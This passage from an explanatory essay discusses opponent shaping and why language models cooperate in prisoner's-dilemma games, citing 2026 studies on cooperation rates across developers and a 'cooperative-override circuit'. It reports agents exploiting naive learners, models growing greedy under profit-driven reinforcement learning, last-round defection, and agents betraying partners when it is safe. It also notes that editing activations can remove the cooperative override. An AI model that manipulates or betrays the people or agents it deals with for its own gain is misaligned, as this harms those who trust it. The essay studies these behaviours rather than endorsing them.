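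One-sided shaping can also help the weaker party in richer games. In CleanUp-lite, Meulemans and colleagues' shapers exploited the naive learners by leaving them more of the cleaning than equal partners would. But the naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less zapping.

Shaping is a way to influence another agent. Whether it leads to cooperation depends on what the shaper wants and how well the other agent can resist. When two agents are equally capable, manipulation may fail, leaving reciprocity as the best remaining option. But advanced agents will often deal with people and older systems as well as their equals, so evidence from equally capable pairs covers only some of their relationships.

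### Why do language models cooperate now?

Current language models often cooperate without any training in shaping. Their cooperation might come from human text, their developers' training choices, instructions, or a tendency to cooperate with similar agents. These explanations make different predictions.

| Source of cooperation | With one lasting partner instead of changing partners | In a last round that the agent knows about |
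|---|---|---|
| Strategic reciprocity | More cooperation | Defection |
| Imitation of people | More cooperation, if people behave that way | Some cooperation |
| A cooperative character or instruction | Little difference | Continued cooperation |
| Similarity to the co-player | Depends on who the partner is | Continued cooperation with similar agents |

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several open-weight models with human players. People cooperated more with a fixed opponent than with changing opponents, as expected if they hoped to be repaid. The models as a group cooperated somewhat less with a fixed opponent. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated almost all the time in both conditions. Their behaviour is more consistent with a general habit of cooperating than with strategic reciprocity, and they don't imitate people very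 accurately.

Developers' choices seem to strongly affect how much a model cooperates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer was the best predictor of a model's cooperation rate. Over four generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's.

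If human text were the main cause, we would expect smaller differences between developers' models, since developers probably train on much of the same text. The changes between generations also make it risky to extrapolate from today's models to more advanced ones. Greater capability evidently doesn't push all developers' models in the same direction.

Affonso also looked at games with a known last round, after which nobody can punish a defection. Anthropic's most capable models still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, which suggests a cooperative character. Google's newest models cooperated in the earlier rounds but always defected in the last one. A strategic reciprocator would behave this way, but a model could learn this behavior from shaping, from reading game theory or from reasoning about the rules.

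*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a mechanism inside language models that suppresses equilibrium play, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defection. The researchers could control this mechanism directly, and turning it down made an agent more exploitative. When different agents played one another, a single equilibrium player caused cooperation to collapse among the others.

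On this account, the models cooperate because something overrides a selfish strategy they could also play. Explaining that would not require opponent shaping. Anyone who can edit a model's internal activations could remove the override, so the cooperation may be less secure than a strategy that benefits the agent itself.

Training for profit may also weaken cooperation. Piche and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made initially cooperative models greedy. The shaping experiments are more relevant here because they suggest how a developer could train a model for its own return without losing reciprocity. They don't explain why the model was cooperative in the first place.

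### Would agents that can reason need gradients?

An advanced agent could find a reciprocal strategy without gradients. LOLA agents need many updates to reach something like tit-for-tat, whereas a language model can read a description of the game, recognise the dilemma and recall the strategy. It might then propose terms, explain how it will respond to a breach or ask for a contract, none of which LOLA's game allows.

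A model can know a strategy without being able to carry it out in every setting. Piche and colleagues' untrained model could follow tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but not reliably in negotiation. A stronger model may do better, because the difficulty in negotiation was recognising what counted as a fair claim or a breach.

Reasoning can also make an agent less likely to cooperate, for instance when it knows which round is last and works backwards from that round. Two agents that reason well would probably agree on what each outcome is worth, but in a bargaining game they could still disagree about which outcome is fair.

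Gradients would still matter during training, because the rewards influence how an agent uses its reasoning. A model trained only on its own profits might use its knowledge of tit-for-tat to betray someone when it is safe, while one trained among varied agents that retaliate might use that knowledge to maintain a relationship.

An agent could also shape a co-player by reasoning alone, without calculating a derivative. For example, a shopping agent might refuse a slightly overpriced laptop because it expects the merchant's developer to train the merchant's agent on the conversation and so lower future prices. The shopping agent would still need much of the information LOLA's formula requires, including whether the developer plans to retrain the merchant's agent.
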